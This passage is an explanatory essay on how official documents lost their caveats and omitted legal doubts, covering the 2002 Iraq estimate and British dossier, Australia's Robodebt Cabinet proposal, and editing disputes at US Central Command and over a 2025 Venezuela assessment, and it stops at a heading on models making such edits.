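| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
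| Tubes | The Energy Department "assesses that the tubes probably are not part of the program" | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The Air Force "does not agree" that they are mainly for delivering such weapons | No mention of the Air Force's dissent |

Pillar told the Senate committee that his reason for removing the first person was purely stylistic, and that the heading "key judgments" showed readers that these were assessments. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject had expressed doubt almost without using "we", through words such as "apparently" and "probably". An AI system asked to remove the first person could easily remove the doubt with it, as the staff did in 2002.

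The officials left out the dissenters' names because they feared that if Iraq learned that an American agency believed the rocket explanation, it could use this as a cover story. But the white paper revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could learn this anyway. Leaving out the names mainly kept the public from learning that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

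The drafters also added the words "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents. In the secret estimate, the agencies had expected Iraq to attempt attacks on the U.S. homeland only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge.

Some of the doubt was already missing from the estimate, so comparing the two documents understates how much was lost. Both state flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst told the committee that "we assess" would have been more accurate there too. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them.

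### What the president read each morning

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles for the president and a few senior officials. The White House refused to show the Senate committee any articles on Iraq, but let the Robb-Silberman Commission see a limited selection. The commission found that these had the same faults as the estimate, "only in a magnified manner". Some titles were more alarming than the articles themselves. The articles often gave no sign of uncertainty, and they dismissed contrary evidence as an Iraqi "cover story" without saying why.

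Repetition made thin evidence look stronger. When an official asked a question about an article, the answer usually went out as another article, so other readers saw the subject again. Several questions from one official could produce a series of articles with no new evidence.

In its letter to the president, the commission blamed "attention-grabbing headlines" and repetition for overstating the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The claim that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories was especially open to this effect. Almost all of it came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service would not let the Americans question. He supplied about 100 reports, while each of the other sources on the subject supplied one. In the estimate, the agencies credited the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

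The White House (2005) quoted the commission to show that the intelligence in the daily briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress had received. But in the same passage, the commission called the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. The president and Congress could therefore have received much the same evidence and formed different impressions of its strength.

The briefs' effect on decisions is harder to establish. Robb said senior officials read the brief only to learn what would "drive the president's schedule" that day, according to UPI (2005). Such readers would have had little reason to study the sourcing. His co-chairman, Silberman, suggested that a steady stream of exaggerated reports had misled the president. But he also said the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead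 wrong'*.

### Britain's 45 minutes

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior policy officials, writes the main intelligence assessments for ministers. It was more careful about the aluminium tubes than most American intelligence agencies were. It noted that Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges, but that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

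The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, with a foreword by Prime Minister Tony Blair. Its best-known claim came from a single line of reporting. In a secret assessment on 9 September, the Joint Intelligence Committee had written that chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing" within 45 minutes, if moved from forward storage sites. A later draft of the dossier said Iraq's forces "may be able to deploy" such weapons in that time. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out that "may" was weaker than the wording in the draft's summary. The committee's chairman, John Scarlett, changed the wording, and the published dossier said the forces "are able to deploy" the weapons. Scarlett maintained that the change brought the sentence into line with the intelligence.

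By then the sentence no longer mentioned the storage sites or indicated which weapons it meant. Intelligence officials believed that the report referred to short-range battlefield munitions, not to missiles that could hit another country. Blair wrote in the foreword that some weapons could "be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them", and London's *Evening Standard* announced "45 minutes from attack". Ordinary readers could not have guessed that the claim was about artillery, though an experienced analyst might have.

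A review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, concluded in 2004 that the committee should not have included the claim without explaining what it referred to. He noted that this had led to suspicions that officials chose the claim for its "eye-catching character". He thought the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence but not beyond them, and he called it a "serious weakness" that the committee's warnings about thin evidence were not clear to readers. The committee had described the intelligence as "sporadic and patchy" in March 2002, but Blair told parliament that September that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

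Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, was harsher about Blair's foreword. Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the intelligence had not established this, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. He concluded that ministers had presented the threat with "a certainty that was not justified", but found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

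### Orders, hints and honest mistakes

Politicization means shaping analysis to suit a preferred policy, whether under pressure from above or from a wish to please or persuade. Both American inquiries looked for it and found no analyst who had changed a judgement because of political pressure. The commission's interviewees also insisted they had believed their conclusions. Officials had asked many questions and set tight deadlines, but the commission considered this legitimate.

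Pillar disagreed in a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the administration had used intelligence mainly to justify a decision it had already made. In his account, analysts knew which answers it would welcome and leaned toward them, perhaps without noticing, so nobody had to give an order. He was describing his own workplace, and he later said he regretted his part in the white paper.

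The political scientist Joshua Rovner gives a more general explanation in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Leaders who have publicly committed to a disputed policy need to persuade doubters, and the support of intelligence agencies is unusually persuasive because people expect them to have secret knowledge and no political stake. Leaders therefore have a reason to push the agencies to agree, either directly or by making their preferences known and rewarding those who share them. In Rovner's account, Bush and Blair both needed this support in 2002 to win over sceptical legislators and voters.

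The timing partly fits this explanation. As late as December 2001, the American agencies wrote only of "possible preparation for a renewed uranium enrichment program". Their sudden shift to firmer claims in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004). An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus.

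Other evidence points to an honest mistake. The CIA took its position on the tubes in April 2001, and the agencies had raised their estimate of the germ-weapons threat in 2000, before Bush took office. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 war and feared doing so again. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts at the weapons centre said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytic directorate. The pressure to conform at the centre may therefore have been no greater than elsewhere in the directorate.

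The CIA also resisted pressure over Iraq's links to al-Qaida. A military analyst working in the Pentagon's policy office wrote that the agency's interpretation of those links "ought to be ignored", and her critique went to the defense secretary. The CIA kept to broadly the same cautious view in its later papers.

Interviews may reveal an order or a threat, but they can't settle whether pressure influenced the analysts, because an analyst who had unconsciously adjusted to a superior's wishes would truthfully deny having felt any. Indirect pressure probably explains the confident wording and the lack of challenge in late 2002 better than it explains the original belief that Iraq had weapons.

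Some of the distortion also happened after the agencies had finished their work. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that administration officials had left out caveats and probabilities when they spoke in public. When the Senate committee completed its later investigation, Senator Jay Rockefeller said that officials had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even non-existent (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

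### Why the safeguards failed

Of the estimate's caveats, the dissent notes worked best. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, the Air Force about the drones and the State Department about the nuclear programme, and all three recorded their views in the estimate before the war. But the estimate presented these views as minority votes. One senior CIA official complained that the FBI had "the same vote" as the Energy Department, even on a subject that only one of them understood. The State Department's dissent on another claim, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, ended up in the section on tubes by accident. Officials dropped it from some later reports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

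The estimate received little expert review. The agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence tried several times to meet about the tubes in the weeks before the estimate, but never did. The National Intelligence Council, which managed the estimate, skipped the usual panel of outside experts because of the deadline. Its vice chairman later said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". He may have been right about most outside experts, but a rocket engineer could have corrected the error about the tubes.

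The agencies also had "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the accepted view, but the Senate committee found no sign that anyone had used them to ask whether Iraq had weapons at all. The CIA hired contractors to examine the tubes but gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day.

Warnings about sources often failed to reach the people who needed them. In May 2002 the Defense Department's human intelligence service issued a notice that one defector was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. That autumn a foreign official told a CIA division chief that another source, known as Curveball, might be a fabricator. At a meeting in December, one of the chief's colleagues argued against relying on Curveball, but a weapons analyst defended him because his reports were detailed and technically sound. The official who had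 called the meeting sided with the analyst.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used both men's claims at the United Nations in February 2003. He had spent days at the CIA trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him of the doubts about either source. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin says he remembers no such conversation.

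The Joint Intelligence Committee's approval was meant to keep the British dossier faithful to the intelligence, but it lent the committee's authority to a document that made the government's case. Brian Jones, who led a team of weapons specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, objected in writing that the draft was too certain about chemical weapons and the 45-minute claim. His superiors replied that a new report had removed the doubts but was too secret for his team to read. Butler concluded that the specialists should have seen it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the report in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

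## Robodebt, 2015: an Australian Cabinet proposal that left out the legal problem

In March 2015 a committee of the Australian Cabinet approved a plan, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Government lawyers had doubted that the plan was lawful, but officials had removed this from the proposal. One department had repeatedly told another in writing that the law did not allow its method, whereas in the Iraq case most officials believed the main conclusion of their papers.

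The fullest account is Catherine Holmes's *Report* (2023) for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry she led. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated, and its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), reproduces many of the drafts and emails.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office knows only the total an employer paid someone and the period it covered, and many employers gave the whole financial year as the period even if the person had worked for only part of it. Averaging, which officials also called "smoothing", divides the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

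Suppose a shop worker earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. She correctly receives the full $500 for 13 fortnights.

Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been only $50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings her bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

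The method is accurate when someone earns a steady wage or the employer reports the exact dates of work. Officials had used it for decades, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement or other evidence that the result was realistic. According to Holmes's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new plan, a computer would compare tax and benefit records in 866,857 cases and apply the average to anyone who did not supply better information.

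The officials had evidence that this would go wrong. In a 2014 test, just over 95 per cent of the debts they calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to a summary of Holmes's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### What the lawyers advised

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Compliance staff at Human Services developed the plan in 2014, under pressure to find savings. In June they wrote that the legislation was "not a barrier" and cited a section of the Social Security Act. Holmes called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section allows a form of averaging only in specific circumstances.

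Human Services described the idea to Social Services at meetings in October. Two Social Services officials who attended later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that one had found the idea laughable and the other had wanted to swear. Neither had let Human Services know.

On 7 November a policy official at Social Services wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend the debts in court. The department's formal legal advice followed on 18 December, in a single sentence warning that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody sent the advice to Human Services before Christmas.

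Colleagues soon made the lawyer's "may not" firmer. On 20 January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that its lawyers had confirmed the method "does not accord" with the law. The courts later supported the firmer wording, so the lawyer had understated the problem.

Human Services consulted its own lawyers too. In January, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, sent them three questions about online notices and what the department could do if someone failed to respond. He didn't ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only the questions he had asked.

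### The words that disappeared

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and asked for ways to protect the "integrity" of welfare spending. The averaging plan went into the resulting brief, first for Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, and then for Morrison. Its wording changed several times over the next three months.

| Date | Document | Averaging | Changing the law |
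|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2014 | Early draft of the Cabinet proposal | "May include" income smoothing | Not required |
| 15 January 2015 | Brief to Payne | "Will use" income smoothing | "May also need change to legislation" |
| 23 January | Draft brief to Morrison | No mention | No mention |
| 12 February | Final brief to both ministers | Implied, but hard to spot | Required, according to Social Services |
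| March | Proposal to the Cabinet committee | No mention | Not required |

The first cut came after Social Services objected to the plan, saying it felt "particularly strongly" about it. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge at Human Services, forwarded the objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Ryman drafted a reply claiming that no legislation set out how to calculate a debt. He then asked his staff, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One answered that she didn't think so.

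Withnell and Ryman later accepted at the royal commission's hearings that this reply had not dealt sensibly with the legal advice. Withnell apparently never sent the reply to Social Services. By 23 January he had removed the references to averaging and the need for a new law from the draft.

Social Services repeated its advice, and the February brief told ministers that the law would have to change, but it no longer made it easy to see that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the two departments would work on the necessary changes. Eleven days later, Human Services had a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed.

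The plan had hardly changed. It still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Holmes therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer used averaging. A law to permit averaging would have had to change the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and she thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

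### Why checking each sentence would not have helped

The proposal did contain a false statement, that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". But a minister who asked about it would probably have heard that Human Services had averaged incomes for decades, which was true. Ryman had made much the same argument in his draft reply. The huge increase in reviews might have seemed suspicious, but the proposal also moved the work online, which appeared to explain the increase.

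The proposal didn't say that the plan still relied on averaging or that lawyers had objected to it, and a reader needed both facts to find the fault. Ministers who didn't know the legal advice existed could not infer anything from its absence, which is when economists expect omission to benefit the person who leaves the information out. Ministers also had little time to ask for earlier drafts, since this was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio alone.

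The omission also misled the people who had objected. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had written in January that she was "concerned about the smoothing proposal". When her department received the Cabinet proposal on 4 March, it no longer mentioned averaging, as though Human Services had accepted the criticism. Holmes accepted that Wilson did not know Human Services still meant to use averaging. But she found that Wilson had avoided asking closely how the plan would work without it, because Human Services resisted advice and the minister wanted the plan to go ahead.

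### Who knew, and what they replied

Holmes concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet. He had told her that he understood the advice from Social Services throughout. The anti-corruption investigators found, more narrowly, that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments prepared the submission. They did not refer him for prosecution because his key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

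Ryman himself had deleted the references to averaging from the Cabinet proposal. He said that Withnell or Scott Britton, the manager who ranked between them, had instructed him to. Holmes could not conclude that Ryman or Britton meant to mislead Cabinet, but she found that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the proposal, knew it was misleading.

Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, accepted that the proposal was likely to mislead Cabinet but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes rejected that explanation and concluded that Campbell had stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the plan and that the savings depended on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

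Payne said she could not recall or explain why the submission no longer mentioned that legislation might be needed, The Canberra Times reported. Holmes decided that Payne was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

She was harsher on Morrison, who took the proposal to the committee. He had testified that officials told him averaging was an established, "foundational" way of working, and she rejected that testimony as untrue. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript* quotes her as calling the Cabinet proposal "a complete reversal of the legal position without explanation". She found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask about the reversal.

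Morrison answered that the advice from Social Services had changed by the time the submission went to Cabinet. He had "great faith in the department", according to the Namoi Valley Independent. The anti-corruption investigators took his side on this point. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which condemned the finding, quotes their report as stating "I do not accept that Mr Morrison should have realised" that the proposal was misleading.

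Morrison had signed a brief with the opposite answer only a month earlier. He could have taken the new answer to mean that his officials had solved the problem, but one question to Social Services would have settled whether they had. His demands may also help explain why nobody volunteered the information. Holmes attributed the departments' failure to give him full and frank advice to pressure for savings from the government and from Morrison himself.

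### What it cost

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead it repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. The government counted more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a July 2023 statement by the Prime Minister of Australia. The larger figure probably includes people who received a debt but never paid it.

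Many of them had little chance to correct the data. Some had moved and never received the letter, while others could not get payslips from employers that had closed. Some confirmed their annual earnings online because the figure was right, with no warning that the department would average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. By July, the minister then in charge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families considered the scheme a factor.

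### The checks that followed

The lawyers at Social Services had identified the problem before the scheme began, but their advice never reached the Cabinet committee. A trial in May and June 2015 gave officials another chance to stop the scheme. Human Services tested the process on 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the department had assumed, so most people would probably have their income averaged. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but a November email recorded Withnell's decision not to send it to her. Holmes could not establish whether Campbell heard the results some other way.

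Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, after the fully automated system had caused a public outcry. Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

Human Services still had no legal advice on whether this use of averaging was lawful. An acting head of the department asked for advice on 6 January 2017, and Holmes found that Campbell told staff to stop preparing it. The department's lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging. The chief counsel, Annette Musolino, did not tell the department's leaders in writing that the arguments were weak, and Holmes inferred that she knew they did not want to hear it. The anti-corruption investigators later found no corrupt conduct by Musolino.

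The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also began an inquiry that January. Social Services supplied a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion as well. They said that Human Services had since changed the plan so that people could correct the data, but the original plan already allowed this. Holmes found that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

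In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers then cited this report against their critics. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the office to leave the question out of its next report. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the 2017 investigation. It did not refer her for prosecution either.

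People with debts could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. Human Services followed their directions in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal these decisions, although an appeal might have led to a wider ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. In mid-2018 Human Services referred one of the decisions to Social Services, which hired the law firm Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

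Two court cases forced the government to change the scheme. In March 2019, during a Federal Court case brought by a woman named Masterton, government lawyers warned Human Services that it could not prove a debt by averaging. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, and asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for his opinion. In September he agreed that averaged tax data was not enough. The government then settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that such data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, nearly five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

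The royal commission began in August 2022, too late to prevent any of the debts. Holmes recommended that every proposal to Cabinet state whether the plan would require a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on that question. The government accepted all her numbered recommendations, at least in principle, and the anti-corruption investigators reported that those on the budget process are now in force.

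Attaching the legal advice is probably the more useful safeguard. The 2015 proposal already included a wrong answer about legislation, and the lawyer's one sentence from December 2014 would have given ministers a reason to question that answer. But departments can attach only the advice they have, and Human Services had sent its own lawyers three questions without asking whether averaging was lawful.

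## Pressure on analysts: US Central Command and the 2025 Venezuela assessment

In 2015 two members of the intelligence staff at US Central Command complained that their superiors were editing reports to make the war against Islamic State look more successful. Investigators had thousands of drafts but could not show that anyone meant to mislead. In 2025 an aide to the director of national intelligence asked analysts to rewrite an assessment of Venezuela that contradicted President Trump. The aide gave a political reason in an email. The analysts kept their main judgement, and two of their leaders lost their jobs.

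### From "flee" to "leave"

Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. It began bombing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014, two months after the group captured Mosul, while American troops trained and advised the Iraqi army. The command's intelligence analysts, who would normally have reported only on the enemy, now also had to report on how well the Iraqi army was fighting, which meant reporting on the work of the colleagues training it.

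The two complaints went to an inspector general on 28 May 2015, eleven days after Islamic State took the city of Ramadi. One complainant wrote that senior officials had imposed a "false narrative" in which the Iraqi army was doing well and Islamic State was struggling. He blamed Major General Steven Grove, the command's director of intelligence; Grove's deputy, Gregory Ryckman; and a senior analyst, William Rizzio. He could not produce a falsified report, and said the narrative had built up through months of small daily edits. Other analysts said they needed more sources to report bad news than good news.

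The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) gives examples of the edits. An editor changed "flee" to "leave" in a draft about Iraqi soldiers who allegedly dropped their weapons and ran. Another editor changed "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". An analyst wrote that the Iraqi army had "lost control" of a city, but in the final version the army "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods".

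Grove's team said they wanted standard military terms and less emotional language, and that many of the civilian analysts did not know the terms. Ryckman argued that a dictionary would show no big difference between "slow" and "deliberate", but "deliberate" suggests that the army chose its pace, which could matter to a general deciding whether the army needed help.

### What the drafts showed

The inspector general's team interviewed 120 people under oath and searched 17 million files. Of the 82 Central Command analysts it interviewed, 40 believed that leaders had imposed a narrative or demanded more proof for assessments that contradicted reports from the field.

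To test the claim independently, the team randomly sampled 140 of the 1,301 intelligence products issued between May 2014 and September 2015. They found first and final versions of 137 and counted the changes that made either side look stronger or weaker.

| Change between first and final version | Islamic State stronger | Islamic State weaker | Iraqi army stronger | Iraqi army weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
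| Overall tone of a product | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Individual edits | 15 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

Only the individual edits about Islamic State clearly lean the way the complainants described, by 30 to 15. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time. But several edits often came from the same product, so the split is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, and the inspector general found that it was not statistically significant. For October 2014 to January 2015, just after the leaders tightened their control of editing, the split was 10 to 4 and narrowly missed the threshold for significance, with 87 per cent confidence against a required 90. This is weak evidence of a tilt but doesn't rule one out.

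The results for overall tone seem to contradict the complaints, because nine products ended up making Islamic State look stronger and fewer made it look weaker. However, six of the nine dated from before October 2014. From then on, three products made the group look stronger and four made it look weaker.

The comparison would also have missed any softening that analysts did in their first drafts. The inspector general found that some analysts had begun to "self-censor" and no longer submitted assessments that they thought would conflict with their leaders' view.

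### Not false, but more optimistic

The inspector general defined falsification as writing or editing something the person knew to be inaccurate, and found no evidence of it. Few witnesses had alleged it, and one analyst preferred the words "distorted" or "watered down" to "falsified". The inspector general also found no systematic or intentional distortion and no misconduct, but did find "some basis" for the analysts' suspicions.

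Part of this basis was Grove's preference for intelligence that commanders in the field had confirmed. As a result, his staff sometimes left out unconfirmed reports that they could have included with a caveat. Ryckman told one analyst "NEVER" to comment on certain Iraqi army actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters, then changed this to "VERY SELDOM". This meant that bad news about the Iraqi army often depended on confirmation from the Americans working with it.

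The inspector general also criticised the management. Editors often made changes at night, after the authors had gone home, and seldom explained them. In October 2014 analysts told Rizzio that some of them thought the leaders were "cooking the books". The head of the command's intelligence centre said he had warned Grove of such concerns eight or ten times, but Grove remembered only one. The inspector general made 28 recommendations on management, including anonymous ways to raise concerns and regular analysis of alternative explanations. Central Command had disbanded its four-person red team in 2013, a year before the crisis. The inspector general also recommended that senior officials review the performance of the people named in the report.

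The House Joint Task Force (2016) had reached a harsher conclusion five months earlier. It found that Central Command's assessments of four campaigns were consistently more positive than those of other agencies, and usually more optimistic than events justified. Leaders had used reports from the field to soften assessments, and no interviewee gave an example of leaders using such reports to reach a gloomier one. But the task force interviewed only ten people in full, with Defense Department officials in the room, and received only some of the documents it requested. Its three members were also all Republican congressmen, and the president running the war was a Democrat.

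The two reports conflict less than they first appear to, because the inspector general looked mainly for intent and for a pattern in the edits, while the congressmen asked whether the finished products were too hopeful. Some of the inspector general's witnesses from other agencies thought the products were too hopeful. One intelligence official, who had worked in the field, placed them within the feasible range but at its "most aspirational" end. Grove could have sincerely wanted well-confirmed intelligence and still given his commander too hopeful a picture.

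### A judgement that survived: Venezuela, 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which had managed the 2002 Iraq estimate, about the Venezuelan government's ties to the gang Tren de Aragua. The answer had legal consequences because the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the US government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. Using the act against gang members therefore appeared to require a link to a foreign state.

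In a memo dated 26 February, the council concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump proclaimed that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime", and his administration flew several planeloads of alleged members to a prison in El Salvador. The *New York Times* revealed the memo on 20 March.

Four days later Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, emailed Michael Collins, the council's acting head. People briefed on the emails described them to Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the *Times*. Kent wanted the council to "rethink" its assessment and, by the end of the week, produce one that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

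Many of Kent's requests were about framing. He wanted the memo to state plainly that Venezuela gave the gang's leaders sanctuary before explaining what the agencies knew about the leaders' relationship with the government. He also wanted more about President Biden's border policies. Collins accepted some of the edits.

The new memo, dated 7 April, kept the main judgement that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI dissented in part because it believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Most of the other agencies did not find the FBI's evidence, which came from migrants in custody, credible, partly because they had not seen the messages and payments that such an arrangement would probably involve.

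In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, praises the memo for explaining the dispute. The analysts spent half a page on how they had weighed the law-enforcement sources, and listed signs that would change their minds. The Iraq estimate gave readers no such help in judging the source known as Curveball.

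Harding also offers an innocent explanation for Kent's request. Officials often ask analysts to revisit old judgements, and new interviews with detained migrants might have justified an update. Kent's defenders said he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. Gabbard's office called the *Times* story "false and fabricated" and accused Collins and his deputy of politicizing intelligence themselves. Gabbard called both men biased and fired them. CSIS found the accusation "extremely difficult to believe".

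If the *Times* quoted Kent accurately, his stated reason is strong evidence against the innocent explanation. New interviews might have justified a new memo, but protecting Gabbard and the president from criticism would not. Details about Biden's border policy also would not help show whether Venezuela's government directed the gang.

The White House had received the council's judgement before Trump signed the proclamation, so better drafting would not have prevented the decision. The memo did later give critics and lawyers evidence against it.

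### After the firings

The dismissals may have affected more people than the emails did. *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) reports that Gabbard cut her office's staff by about 40 per cent in 2025. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that after she left, the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 more people within a week in June 2026. The same office had directed the 2015 survey in which about 40 per cent of respondents at Central Command reported an attempt to distort or suppress analysis.

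The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys employees each year. *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes Shane Harris's report in *The Atlantic* that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The agency has not published the results, and Harris could not establish how many people responded. The survey may have reached analysts who would never accuse a superior by name, but the public learned of it only through a leak.

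Jim Himes, a Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that analysts now hesitate to write on controversial subjects. He plans to investigate whether they have censored themselves to avoid retaliation. Himes is a political opponent of the administration, but Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, also argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are leading analysts to stay silent. Himes's committee will face the same difficulty as the inspector general did in 2015, because there are no edits to find if analysts were too afraid to write an assessment in the first place.

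### How long each channel took

| Channel | Dispute | What it revealed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling superiors | Central Command | Nothing to outsiders | Over seven months before the formal complaints |
| Press | Central Command | The dispute, with errors | About 15 weeks after the complaints |
| Congress | Central Command | Survey results and a comparison with other agencies | Over 14 months after the complaints |
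| Inspector general | Central Command | Edits, drafts and sworn testimony | 20 months after the complaints |
| Press | Venezuela | The first memo's conclusion | 22 days after the memo |
| Disclosure law | Venezuela | The second memo, with redactions | 28 days after the memo |
| Press | Venezuela | Kent's emails | Eight weeks after the first email |

Journalists reported quickly but made mistakes that outsiders could not check. The Daily Beast reported in September 2015 that 50 Central Command analysts had formally complained, when only two people had. Fox News described emails telling analysts to "cut it out" and "toe the line", but the Department of Defense Inspector General searched about two million emails and found none that used those phrases about assessments of the war.

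In the Venezuela case, readers could check the reporting against the memo itself once it was released on 5 May 2025. Gabbard had claimed that the leakers twisted the intelligence to convey the opposite of what it found. The memo confirmed the earlier reports, according to *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025), a statement by Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had requested the memo. Lawyers for Venezuelans facing deportation then asked a federal appeals court to accept the memo as evidence, in the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025).

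The release was so quick partly because Kent was pleased with the new memo and ordered it declassified. Few requesters can expect a release this quick. The memo also did not show what Kent had asked for, which readers learned only from the leaked emails.

The inspector general was the slowest but obtained the best evidence, including drafts that the congressmen never received. By the time the report came out in January 2017, the general who had led Central Command during the dispute had retired. The annual survey could have led to improvements sooner, since the agencies received its results in December 2015, but eight months later the House Joint Task Force found that the agencies had taken no visible steps to improve conditions for the analysts.

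### When a model makes the changes

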